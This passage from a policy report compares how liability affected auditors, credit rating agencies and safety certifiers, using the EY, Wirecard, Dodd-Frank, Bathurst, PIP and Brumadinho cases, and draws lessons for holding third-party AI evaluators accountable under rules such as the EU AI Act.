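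The sum still mattered to EY. Its British firm set aside another £188 million for fines and legal claims in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Boosts UK Funds for Fines, Legal Claims as Audit Woes Mount* (2026). The NMC settlement alone was almost six times the £18.2 million in financial sanctions that the FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) records for all its cases in a year. Private lawsuits can therefore take far more from an auditor than the regulator does, though in this case the settlement came almost six years after the collapse.

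Because of the settlement, the judge also never decided how well hidden a fraud must be to excuse an auditor for missing it, or how much to reduce the damages when the client's own managers committed the fraud. The second question became more relevant in November 2026, when an Abu Dhabi court found that NMC's founder, B. R. Shetty, had knowingly taken part in an eight-year fraud (Paul, 2026, *Abu Dhabi court finds NMC Health founder Dr BR Shetty liable*). Auditors still do not know what a court would expect of them in such a case, which makes it harder to choose the right amount of care and gives them another reason to avoid companies that look like NMC.

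The Wirecard claims are further from being resolved. EY gave clean opinions on the company's accounts for 2014 to 2018. According to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*, EY warned Wirecard twice in writing in March 2017 that there was too little proof of some of its revenue, and threatened to qualify its opinion, but signed without reservation on 5 April. If that account is right, EY found grounds for doubt and gave a clean opinion anyway, which is the decision that the threat of losing money is meant to prevent.

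Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, sued EY in Stuttgart in 2023 for €1.5 billion (Reuters, *Wirecard lawsuit against EY claims 1.5 billion euros in damages*, 2023). Five audits at the old cap of €4 million each would yield at most €20 million, so his claim for the audits themselves depends heavily on proving intent. In December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice helped him by ordering EY to open its files for 2016 onwards, including internal working papers that a lower court had let it withhold. He had asked too late for the files on 2014 and 2015. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000, its only fine against the firm so far, and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. The ban probably cost EY much more than the fine. Some existing clients, such as Commerzbank, had already decided to leave.

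Shareholders have had less success. Fiedler (2025), in *BGH*, explains that about 50,000 of them filed claims worth €8.5 billion against Wirecard's estate, which has only about €650 million. The Federal Court of Justice held that shareholders cannot claim as ordinary creditors. EY is the obvious target because it can still pay. But a Bavarian court decided in February 2025 that investors could not include EY in a model case, in which one lawsuit settles common questions for thousands of others. Model cases cover false information given to the market, and the court reasoned that Wirecard had published the accounts and the audit opinions, while EY had only delivered its opinions to Wirecard. Knauth (2026), in *Bundesgerichtshof*, reported in October that the Federal Court of Justice had rejected the appeals of more than 1,000 investors.

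The ruling does not prevent investors from suing EY individually for breach of its duties as auditor. Their lawyers welcomed it and want to restart suits that courts had put on hold, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). The same court had already ruled in February that a lending bank's case should never have been paused for the model case, according to Glade Michel Wirtz's *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG* (2026). In the United States, investors gave up their class action in November 2025, telling the court that there was no money to recover. In the more than six years since Wirecard failed, German courts have mostly ruled on which claims may go forward and which papers EY must hand over.

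## Credit rating agencies: what happened when they became easier to sue

Auditors have faced lawsuits for a century. Credit rating agencies do a similar job, but lawsuits barely affected them until 2010, when Congress made them much easier to sue. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, from AAA for the safest down to D for a borrower already in default. Grades of BBB− and above are "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative grade", or junk. For decades regulators barred many funds, banks and insurers from holding speculative-grade debt, or made them keep more capital against it. A grade therefore affected who could buy a bond as well as its price.

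### Issuer-pays and ratings shopping

Investors paid for ratings by subscription until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging the issuer, the company or bank that sells the debt. Grundfest and Petrova, in *Buyer Owned and Controlled Rating Agencies*, attribute much of this change to the photocopier, because subscribers could hand copies to people who had not paid. Under this issuer-pays model, the agencies have the usual conflict of interest from being paid by the client they assess, and the market has very few firms. In 2010 S&P produced 42% of the ratings from officially recognised American agencies, Moody's 37% and Fitch 18%.

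Ratings shopping is when an issuer asks several agencies for a provisional view and then hires the most generous one. This inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond has a 2% chance of default, and three agencies estimate that chance at 1%, 2% and 3%. Their average is right, but the issuer publishes only the 1% estimate. Agencies that keep losing business this way also have a reason to loosen their standards.

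Ratings shopping did the most damage in mortgage securities. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and divided the income into slices. Losses hit the lowest slice first, so the top slice could be much safer than the average loan in the pool. A bank that knew an agency's model could adjust the slices until as much of the pool as possible just qualified for AAA. In April 2007 an S&P employee told a colleague that they should not be rating a certain deal. The colleague replied, "It could be structured by cows and we would rate it." In 2006 Moody's gave AAA ratings to about 30 mortgage-related securities a day, and 83% of them later lost that rating. By 2010 Moody's and S&P had cut to junk more than 90% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007.

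The payment model cannot be the whole explanation, because issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary company bonds, and the agencies were much stricter with those. In 2001 only about 6% of American investment-grade corporate debt had the top grade. One difference is that thousands of companies issue bonds occasionally, while a handful of investment banks arranged most mortgage deals and could each take a lot of business elsewhere. Moody's revenue from mortgage securities and similar products grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, when it made up 44% of the company's total revenue. These products were also new, so the agencies had no track record in rating them to protect and little past data for checking their models. AI evaluators have a few large clients and a product that changes every few months, so their situation is closer to the mortgage business than to company bonds.

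### Two protections against lawsuits

Before 2010 the agencies had a good defence in American courts. They argued that a rating is an opinion on a matter of public interest, which the First Amendment protects much as it protects a newspaper editorial. Where courts agreed, a plaintiff had to show that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Most cases ended before trial, often before the plaintiff could see any internal documents. In 2009 a federal judge in New York rejected this defence in a case over complex securities sold to a limited group of investors.

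The other defence was Rule 436(g), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in the early 1980s. Section 11, the strict law that auditors face over offering documents, covers outside experts only if they consent to be named. Under Rule 436(g), a rating from a recognised agency did not count as an expert's work, so an issuer could print "AAA" in the document without the agency's consent, and the agency took on no Section 11 liability.

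The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 weakened both defences. Investors who sue an agency for fraud now need only present facts suggesting that it knowingly or recklessly failed either to investigate the security reasonably or to have someone else verify its facts. The act also repealed Rule 436(g), so an issuer would need the agency's written consent to print a rating in an offering document, and an agency that consented would be liable as an expert, like an auditor.

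### The freeze of July 2010

By the time President Obama signed the act on Wednesday 21 July, S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, had refused to let issuers publish their ratings in offering documents. An ordinary company could leave the rating out, but sellers of asset-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of loans, could not. SEC rules required the issuer to disclose the rating and name the agency if the sale depended on the securities getting a minimum rating, as it usually did. The issuer needed the agency's consent to publish the rating, and no agency would give it.

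That same Wednesday, Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, pulled a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans, and a second issuer reportedly did the same (Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*).

The repeal took effect on Thursday 22 July. Meredith Cross, who ran the SEC's corporation finance division, announced in her *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (2010) that relief would follow within a day. That evening her staff sent a "no-action letter", a promise not to recommend enforcement against a particular practice. The letter was addressed to Ford but let all issuers of asset-backed securities omit the required rating information for the next six months. Ford revived its sale and priced it before the end of the month.

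On 23 November the SEC staff extended the relief "pending further notice" in a second letter to Ford, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010). The staff noted that the agencies were still unwilling to consent and that registered sales would have to stop if the relief expired. The staff preferred registered sales with no rating in the document to private sales with fewer protections. Registration itself protects investors, because it requires detailed disclosure and makes other parties liable for it.

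This is the clearest case of refusal in any of the industries compared here, but the agencies refused only the liability and kept doing the work. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Prices ABS Amid Uncertainty* shows that Fitch published a separate report on Ford's deal while its rating was missing from the offering document. The agencies lost almost nothing by refusing, because investors could still find the ratings and the agencies could still collect their fees. Meanwhile, Ford could not borrow and the SEC faced a stalled market, so the SEC gave way within two days.

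This was possible because Section 11 applies only to experts who consent. If Congress had made an agency liable for any rating it sold, wherever the rating appeared, the agency could have avoided liability only by giving up the fee. A legislature that requires AI developers to publish an outside audit before releasing a model could create the same problem. If auditors become liable only when they agree to publication, the few firms able to do the work can all decline, and the government must then either block every release or waive the requirement.

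Companies that issue corporate bonds can leave ratings out of their filings, so the SEC did not need to suspend any requirement in that market. They can also mention ratings without the agencies' consent in some cases. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted an exception for "issuer disclosure-related" ratings information, such as a company's discussion of how a downgrade would affect its borrowing costs. Section 11 therefore hardly applies to the agencies in either market.

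In 2011 the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, which had welcomed the act for imposing a "duty of competence" on agencies, wrote to the SEC to object to the two letters. The relief was still in place in January 2022, when ten organisations and individuals asked the SEC to withdraw it in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022). The SEC does not appear to have done so since. The repeal of Rule 436(g) is still law in 2026, but a staff letter meant to last six months seems to have kept it from having much effect for 16 years.

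### Did easier lawsuits improve ratings?

The change to fraud suits did take effect, along with wider powers for the SEC to punish agencies. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) tested whether ratings of company bonds then improved. They collected 26,625 rating announcements, including new ratings, upgrades, downgrades and confirmations, that the three large agencies made about American companies outside finance between January 2006 and May 2012. About 18,600 came before the act and 8,000 after it. The economy was recovering over this period, so they adjusted the comparison for each company's finances, such as its debts, profits and size, and for how much its share price moved.

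After credit rating agencies became easier to sue, their ratings did not predict defaults better, and investors did not react more when a rating changed. Both should have happened if the threat of lawsuits had made agencies more careful. Agencies rated companies in similar condition more harshly and issued more "false warnings" (speculative-grade ratings on bonds that did not default within a year). Prices fell less after a downgrade, and reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

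| Measure | All industries | Industries where Fitch was weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative-grade rating | 1.19 times as high after the act | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade | 1.02% before, 0.65% after | 1.49% before, 0.40% after |
| Average fall in the company's share price after a downgrade | 2.46% before, 1.25% after | Smaller by 2.98 percentage points after |

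Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies protected themselves instead of improving their work. Investors may sue when an investment-grade bond defaults, but not when a junk bond pays in full. An agency can therefore reduce its legal risk by lowering all its ratings slightly, without doing any extra research. Investors notice and start to give downgrades less weight, so some of what the agency's analysts know no longer reaches the market. The first section described this danger of one-sided penalties.

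The right-hand column is the best evidence for their reading. Earlier research by Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P gave more generous and less accurate ratings in industries where Fitch competed strongly. If the act had corrected inflated ratings, ratings should have fallen most in those industries. Instead they fell where Fitch was weak, with no significant change elsewhere. Where Fitch was weak, the two larger agencies expected more future profit and so had more to lose from a scandal.

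Other parts of the evidence are less solid, because the harm appears only after adjusting for the improvement in companies' finances and so depends on that adjustment being correct. Without the adjustments, the share of announcements that counted as false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%, and the average rating rose from BB+ to BBB−.

The term "false warning" also overstates what the study measures. A junk rating is not a forecast of default within a year, and very few junk bonds default that quickly. Almost every junk rating therefore counts as false, and the measure largely repeats the finding that ratings got harsher. The result did hold with a two-year window and with a stricter definition of junk. A more serious problem is that no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year of its rating, before or after the act. The study therefore cannot show whether the act reduced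 missed defaults, the errors that had worried Congress.

The weaker reaction to downgrades may also have an innocent explanation. Dimitrov and colleagues report that agencies changed ratings by fewer steps at a time after the act, and smaller downgrades should move prices less.

To test whether the recovery from the financial crisis explained the whole pattern, the researchers ran the same comparison around the 2001 recession. Ratings had become harsher then too, with more false warnings, but the change was unrelated to Fitch's market share, and investors did not react less to downgrades. The researchers also moved the start of the "after" period to July 2009, when the bill first appeared, and then to December 2009, when it gained its main provisions on agencies. The effect grew as the start date moved closer to the bill's signing. This fits with agencies responding to the law, but the trend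 could also have come from agencies slowly rebuilding their reputations after the crisis.

The study also leaves out mortgage securities, where ratings had been most inflated. A bias towards harshness might have helped there, but the market for privately issued mortgage securities had collapsed, leaving little to compare.

Later research is more mixed. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that companies whose bonds were near the junk boundary became less likely to buy a third rating, usually from Fitch, to support a new bond issue. When S&P and Moody's disagreed about whether a bond was junk, the third rating also had much less effect on what the company paid to borrow. Ratings shopping did fall, but liability may not have caused it. Dodd-Frank also required regulators to remove ratings from their rules, which makes a tie-breaking rating less valuable whether or not anyone can sue.

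Harsher ratings also affected the companies being rated. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the act than similar companies without ratings. Some of the lost spending may have been wasteful. According to *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Acquisition Activity* (2025), companies became more selective about takeovers, investors responded better to the deals they made, and the buyers were more likely to have their ratings upgraded afterwards. An AI evaluator that feared only missing dangers might likewise make developers more cautious, but also delay some safe systems.

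### The Bathurst case

The most detailed public account of how an agency reached a bad AAA rating comes from an Australian lawsuit. In 2006 the bank ABN Amro invented a product that was in effect a ten-year bet on the cost of insuring large companies' debts against default. The bets could be as large as 15 times the investors' money and could be raised after losses, a strategy the bank itself compared to a gambler doubling up. If the product's value fell below 10% of the original sum, it would close and investors would lose nearly everything.

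To get an AAA rating, the product had to fail in less than 0.728% of S&P's computer simulations. The trial judgment, Jagot (2012), in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, explains how it passed. The result depended heavily on how volatile insurance costs would be. ABN Amro told S&P that their volatility had averaged 15%, when it was about 28%. S&P could easily have calculated the correct figure but did not. S&P also assumed that insurance costs would stay low for one year before rising. The product would have failed if S&P had assumed two years, and the judge found no rational reason for choosing one year.

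S&P's staff realised by October 2006 that the volatility figure had to rise to 25%. At that figure the product no longer qualified for an AAA rating. On 31 October S&P nevertheless gave that rating to the version that Australian councils would buy. It ran no simulation, reasoning that the product was a copy of an earlier one. A senior analyst who had worked on the ratings wrote that "they had nothing to do with the model!" Thirteen councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of the notes through a local-government finance company and got back less than 10% of it in October 2008.

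The judge held S&P liable for negligence and for misleading investors. S&P could not escape liability by calling the rating an opinion, because an AAA rating also implied that S&P had reasonable grounds for that opinion and had taken reasonable care in forming it. All three appeal judges agreed, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014).

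Two things made this case winnable. The experts agreed that a competent agency had, at a minimum, to test the product under normal conditions and under exceptional but plausible ones. They differed over exact figures, but S&P's fell outside any reasonable range. The councils also had S&P's internal messages. Someone suing an AI evaluator would need both an agreed minimum for the type of test and a record of what the evaluator's staff knew when they signed the report. Even then, a win might not help more sophisticated buyers. CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* argues that a duty of care is much harder to establish towards investors who can assess the risk themselves or pay someone to do so.

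The court awarded about A$15.8 million to the councils and A$16 million to the finance company, according to Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment*. The trial judge held S&P responsible for a third of the councils' award, half of the finance company's, and a third of a A$3.2 million settlement with another investor. S&P's share came to roughly A$14 million, less than three days of its worldwide ratings revenue at the time. Still, the case encouraged others to sue, and by May 2014 two more councils had a claim against S&P before the same court (Rares, 2014, *City of Swan v McGraw-Hill Companies Inc*).

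### The American settlements and the European rule

The large payments came in the United States, under laws older than Dodd-Frank. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P over its mortgage ratings and sought about $5 billion, using a 1989 statute against fraud that affects banks. S&P argued that its public promises of independence were "puffery", advertising talk that no investor should rely on, but the judge rejected this. In February 2015 S&P settled for $1.375 billion, half for the federal government and half for 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law, but it acknowledged in an agreed statement of facts that it had considered the effect on its business with issuers when deciding whether to update one of its rating models.

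Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for about $864 million. CalPERS, a Californian public pension fund that had lost money on products both agencies had rated AAA, received $125 million from S&P and $130 million from Moody's.

S&P's settlement with the authorities was worth about eight months of its ratings revenue, which was $2.03 billion in 2012. Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, so its settlement was worth about four and a half months. Both settlements were much larger relative to revenue than EY's payment over NMC Health, but they look small beside what the agencies had earned from the ratings in dispute. Moody's paid slightly less than the $887 million in revenue it took in from rating mortgage securities and similar products in 2006 alone.

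Suppose Moody's managers had known in 2006 that being caught would cost $864 million, and had thought there was a 30% chance of it. The expected penalty would have been about $259 million, or less than four months of that revenue. A bank that disliked strict ratings could have taken its deals to S&P the same week, while the penalty was more than a decade away. The agencies also didn't lose many clients after the crisis. Moody's profit in 2012 was $690 million, almost back to its 2007 level of $701 million.

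In 2013, the European Union added a right to sue to its rules for credit rating agencies. Under Article 35a, an investor or issuer can claim damages if an agency broke one of a long list of rules, intentionally or through gross negligence, and the breach affected a rating. The list covers matters such as conflicts of interest and rating methods, so a wrong rating is not enough by itself. Investors must also show that they relied on the rating reasonably and with due care. National law defines gross negligence and sets how far an agency may limit its liability in advance, so the same claim could have different outcomes in different countries.

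CMS wondered how many claims, "if any", would follow. The article is still in force in 2026, but there is no well-known case of an investor winning damages under it. A claimant has to prove what happened inside the agency, usually without documents like those that decided the Bathurst case.

### Paying agencies in the debt they rate

Yair Listokin and Benjamin Taibleson proposed putting agencies' money at risk without lawsuits. The issuer would pay the agency in the bonds being rated instead of in cash. An inflated rating raises a bond's price, so the agency would receive fewer bonds for its fee and lose money when the price later fell. Nobody would have to prove negligence, and the agency would lose money on every inflated rating, even when the harm was too small to justify a lawsuit. The agency could lose no more than its fee on each deal, so the losses could never bankrupt it.

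That limit is also the scheme's main weakness. Agencies typically charge 0.04% to 0.05% of the value of a company's bond issue, or about $450,000 on $1 billion. If an overrated $1 billion issue lost 60% of its value, investors would lose $600 million and the agency would lose $270,000. If the generous rating brought in one more deal of the same size, the new fee would more than cover the agency's loss. The scheme would work best on issuers that rarely borrow, but the worst ratings before 2008 were for banks that sought new ratings every few weeks.

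The agency would also have to hold the bonds for years, since it would otherwise sell them before the error came out. It would have to be barred from hedging too, because it could use other trades to cancel the risk. It also needs cash to pay salaries, and Moody's operating expenses in 2012 were $1.65 billion, mostly in cash. GlobalCapital's *Make the rating agencies put their money behind their ratings* discusses a milder version that would pay only part of the fee in bonds, but that would make the penalty even smaller.

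Holding the bonds would distort ratings in both directions. Before a sale, the agency would gain from a rating that was too low, because its fee would buy more bonds at a lower price. After the sale, any downgrade would reduce the value of its own holdings. Grundfest and Petrova discuss similar biases in their own proposal, which would require every rating paid for by an issuer to come with a second one from an agency owned by large investors. They accept that such an agency might rate new bonds too harshly, since its owners want to buy cheaply, and that investors who already hold a bond would rather not see it downgraded.

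No regulator has adopted the idea of paying rating agencies in the debt they rate. The closest equivalent for AI evaluators would be payment in the developer's shares or bonds, which would work even less well. A bond loses value when the borrower cannot repay, which is the risk a credit rating assesses, but a developer's securities can do well for years while its model has a dangerous capability that the evaluator missed.

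## Safety certifiers: breast implants, a collapsed dam and the EU AI Act

In 2010 the rating agencies could refuse legal liability and keep working, because investors could still find their ratings elsewhere. Some manufacturers, by contrast, cannot sell their products without a safety certifier's approval. European law calls these certifiers notified bodies, because a national government designates each one and notifies the European Commission. Most are private companies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the one that does its assessment. After a successful assessment, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the European Union. Makers of many low-risk products can instead declare for themselves that their products meet the rules.

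TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD, two of the best-known certifiers, are separate German companies that grew out of 19th-century associations for inspecting steam boilers. TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of a company that made breast implants from industrial silicone. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary, working as a private consultant rather than a notified body, declared a mining dam stable four months before it collapsed.

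### How PIP deceived its certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland in 1997. The certifier had to audit PIP's quality system, examine the design file for its implants, and return regularly to check that PIP was following the approved system. The rules allowed surprise visits and product tests but did not routinely require them. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant, as it explains in *PIP breast implants* (2023).

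From late 2002 PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel from the American supplier Nusil. A German ruling on the case, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), describes how PIP hid this. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits between November 1998 and March 2006. Before inspections, PIP switched production back to the approved gel and showed the auditors paperwork for that gel only.

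French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation the same month, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was later sentenced to four years in prison. The reinsurer Gen Re puts the number of potential claimants worldwide at more than 400,000, and suggests that claimants turned to the certifier partly because PIP had too little liability insurance.

### One rule, opposite results

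Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the certifier had been obliged to do. According to the court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), a notified body has no general duty to make surprise inspections, test products or examine business records, but it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if there is evidence that a product may break the rules. The court also held that notified bodies work to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients can claim damages.

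Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, then rejected Schmitt's claim. The lower court had found nothing before her operation that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. An American regulator had issued a warning about PIP, but it was about implants filled with salt water, and the certifier learned of it only in 2011. Silicone implants belonged to the highest risk class, but that alone was not enough reason for suspicion. Schmitt's lawyers pointed to a French government report that might have helped her, but they had not explained its contents to the lower courts, and it was too late to do so on appeal.

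In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, applied the same rule and reached the opposite result. PIP had bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year. It had deleted its purchases of unapproved industrial gel from its computer records but had not altered the Nusil figures. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department during their visits. The court held that the gap between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that called for a surprise visit. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud.

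TÜV Rheinland objected that the comparison was much harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to separate the gel from many other raw materials, allow for old stock and cancelled orders, and match the result to one product line. The company said the comparison made sense only if the auditor already had reason to be suspicious. But an auditor would hardly have needed an exact match to notice a year with no purchases.

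Much of the difference between the two countries therefore came from the evidence before the courts. The French judges had the results of a criminal investigation, including PIP's purchasing records and interviews with the certifier's staff, while Schmitt, in the German case, could only argue about what the invoices would have shown.

The rule in Schmitt can also discourage auditors from looking for problems. A certifier that examines purchasing records may become liable for missing what they contain, so it has a reason to leave them unopened and say it had no evidence of a problem. If AI evaluators were liable only for warning signs in their possession, asking a developer for its training logs would increase their legal risk. They would then have the same reason to test only the finished model through an ordinary user account.

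EU lawmakers addressed part of this problem in the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires notified bodies to make a surprise visit to manufacturers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and to test samples. A notified body that skips the visit has clearly broken a rule, so a patient who sues it does not first have to prove that it should have been suspicious.

### What PIP cost the certifier

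A second German ruling, the Bundesgerichtshof's *VII ZR 151/18* (2020), made it easier in principle to sue a notified body. A health insurer sought about €50,000 for operations to remove implants from 26 women. The judges held that the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland did not protect patients, but that patients could sue for a breach of the certifier's legal duties. They reasoned that otherwise a notified body could be liable to the manufacturer for testing too strictly but to nobody for testing carelessly, which is the one-sided penalty described in the first section.

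The ruling led to no payments. The judges sent the case back for a decision on whether TÜV Rheinland had done anything wrong, and by November 2023 the company had announced that the last German claim had failed. It counted more than 240 German decisions in its favour and said courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims.

In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon, France, ordered the certifier to pay €3,400 each to about 1,700 women, roughly €5.8 million in total. An appeal court cleared the company in 2015, which technically obliged the women to repay the money, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP le certificateur TÜV mis hors de cause*. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women but rejected the claims of 6,205 others because they had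 not shown that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021)).

Those provisional payments came to about €40 million. TÜV Rheinland's *2025 Annual Results* (2026) puts its revenue at €2.98 billion, so the payments equal about five days of its current revenue. Final awards are larger per claimant. In 2023 the same appeal court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* describes another case, in which a court awarded more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants.

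The French courts also disagreed about the date from which the certifier was responsible. The appeal court had blamed it for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the court itself said that the auditors should have noticed the missing purchases in November 2004. The Cour de cassation rejected this as contradictory and sent the question to an appeal court in Lyon. As of 2026, there still seems to be no final figure for the cost of the French cases.

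If all 400,000 potential claimants received the average award of €16,555, TÜV Rheinland would owe about €6.6 billion, a ruinous sum equal to more than two years of its revenue. In practice, a woman's chance of compensation from the certifier depended less on her injury than on where she sued, when she had her operation and what the auditors were supposed to check.

The case is weaker evidence on whether liability makes certifiers careful. During the fraud, TÜV Rheinland had little reason to expect that patients could sue it, because no European court had settled the question. The engineers who inspected the dam at Brumadinho faced a much clearer possibility of being sued.

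### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The mud killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn babies. The dam's owner, the mining company Vale, had to give the authorities regular declarations that the dam was stable. Vale chose and paid the engineers who signed these declarations. Engineers from TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary signed the one in September 2018.

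Engineers measure a dam's stability with a safety factor, the ratio of the strength holding it up to the forces pushing it towards collapse. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3 for the type of failure that most worried them, and TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated about 1.09. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which campaigns on corporate abuses, says in *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* that the subsidiary had also reported drainage problems in March 2018, but its recommendations were largely ignored. It says the engineers then adopted new and faulty calculation methods instead of refusing to sign.

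There is direct evidence of commercial pressure. In May 2018 Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer, wrote to colleagues that the dam looked likely to miss the 1.3 standard and that, strictly speaking, they could not sign. He added that a refusal would immediately stop all work at the mine, and that he expected Vale to pressure them, as it always did, and ask whether they would sign anyway. Prosecutors say that another consultancy, Potamos, had calculated a similarly low factor and that Vale then gave the work to TÜV SÜD. If so, the engineers knew that a firm could lose the work by reporting a low factor. Prosecutors also allege that TÜV SÜD wanted to protect its other business with Vale.

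TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It told a German court that Vale had not followed the recommendations in its safety report, according to DW's *German firm in court over Brazil dam collapse*. That is a reasonable argument about who caused the disaster, but a less convincing defence of the declaration. If the dam's stability depended on repairs by Vale, the engineers could have withheld their signature until Vale made them.

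### Nearly eight years of proceedings

Vale agreed in 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion at the time) to repair the damage and compensate the state. TÜV SÜD has offered no compensation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

About 1,400 claimants, including relatives of the dead and the municipality of Brumadinho, are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for roughly 3.2 billion reais (€600 million), according to *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026) by their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead. Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by 'Significant Damages' Claim in Germany* (2021) reports that they chose Germany because they considered the Brazilian courts slow and inefficient. The Munich court held another hearing in May 2026 but must still hear technical experts and witnesses before deciding whether TÜV SÜD is liable. It would work out the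 damages only after that.

The criminal cases have taken just as long. Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020, including Vale's former chief executive, according to DW's *Brazil court allows charges over dam disaster* (2020). The case later moved to the federal courts, where hearings began on 23 February 2026. Fifteen people could now face trial, 11 from Vale and four from TÜV SÜD (Agência Brasil, 2026). The hearings run until May 2027, after which the judge will decide whether to send the case to a jury. Prosecutors in Munich expect to finish their own investigation by early 2027.

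### Why the risk of ruin did not stop the signature

A collapse would lead back to whoever had declared the dam stable. But the engineers would probably be caught only if the dam collapsed, so d in the first section's model was the chance of a collapse. An engineer who signs a doubtful declaration probably believes that the dam will hold, as most dams with poor safety factors do for years. If the engineers put the chance of a collapse at one in 1,000, a €600 million claim meant an expected loss of €600,000. At one in 100, it would be €6 million. These probabilities are illustrative, but a large client like Vale could easily be worth more than €600,000.

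The loss would also fall on different people. The Brazilian office earned the fees, but the claimants pursued the parent company in Munich, which has revenue of more than €3 billion a year. The risk of prison did not stop the engineers either. They faced Vale's displeasure within days, while any punishment was unlikely and far off. Arthur Andersen's partners in Houston had been in much the same position.

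A larger claim for damages would not have changed this much. A second team of engineers could have compared the calculated safety factor of 1.09 with the recommended 1.3 while the dam was still standing. A moderate penalty for every unjustified declaration, whether or not the dam later failed, would have made the certifier far more likely to be caught. The same is true of an AI evaluator that approves a model with a dangerous capability, because years might pass before anyone uses that capability to cause harm, if anyone ever does.

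After the disaster, auditors became much less willing to sign stability declarations. In April 2019 Brazil's mining agency halted operations at more than 50 dams that lacked a valid one. Some auditors were probably right to refuse, since they should not declare an unsafe dam stable. But TÜV SÜD stopped offering dam inspections altogether, according to Insurance Journal. Without an inspection, the public loses the warning that a refusal to sign would give. Penalties for AI evaluators should therefore let them publish a critical or inconclusive report without losing money.

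### Which AI systems need a notified body

The EU AI Act also uses notified bodies, but only for a small part of the market. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess loan applicants. Most developers of these systems check their own compliance.

| AI system | Who assesses it before sale | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it fully follows official EU standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
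| Other listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | A notified body, if the law on that product already requires one | 2 August 2028 |

For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator takes the place of the private certifier. The dates in the table come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law. The original deadlines were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the technical standards were not ready.

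The rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 31* sets them out in the version of the Act in force from July 2026. A notified body must be independent of the developer and the developer's competitors, and may not take on consulting work that would compromise its judgement. The developer still chooses and pays the notified body. A separate article requires a notified body to tell the others when it refuses, suspends or withdraws its approval of a developer's quality system, which makes it somewhat harder to shop for a lenient certifier.

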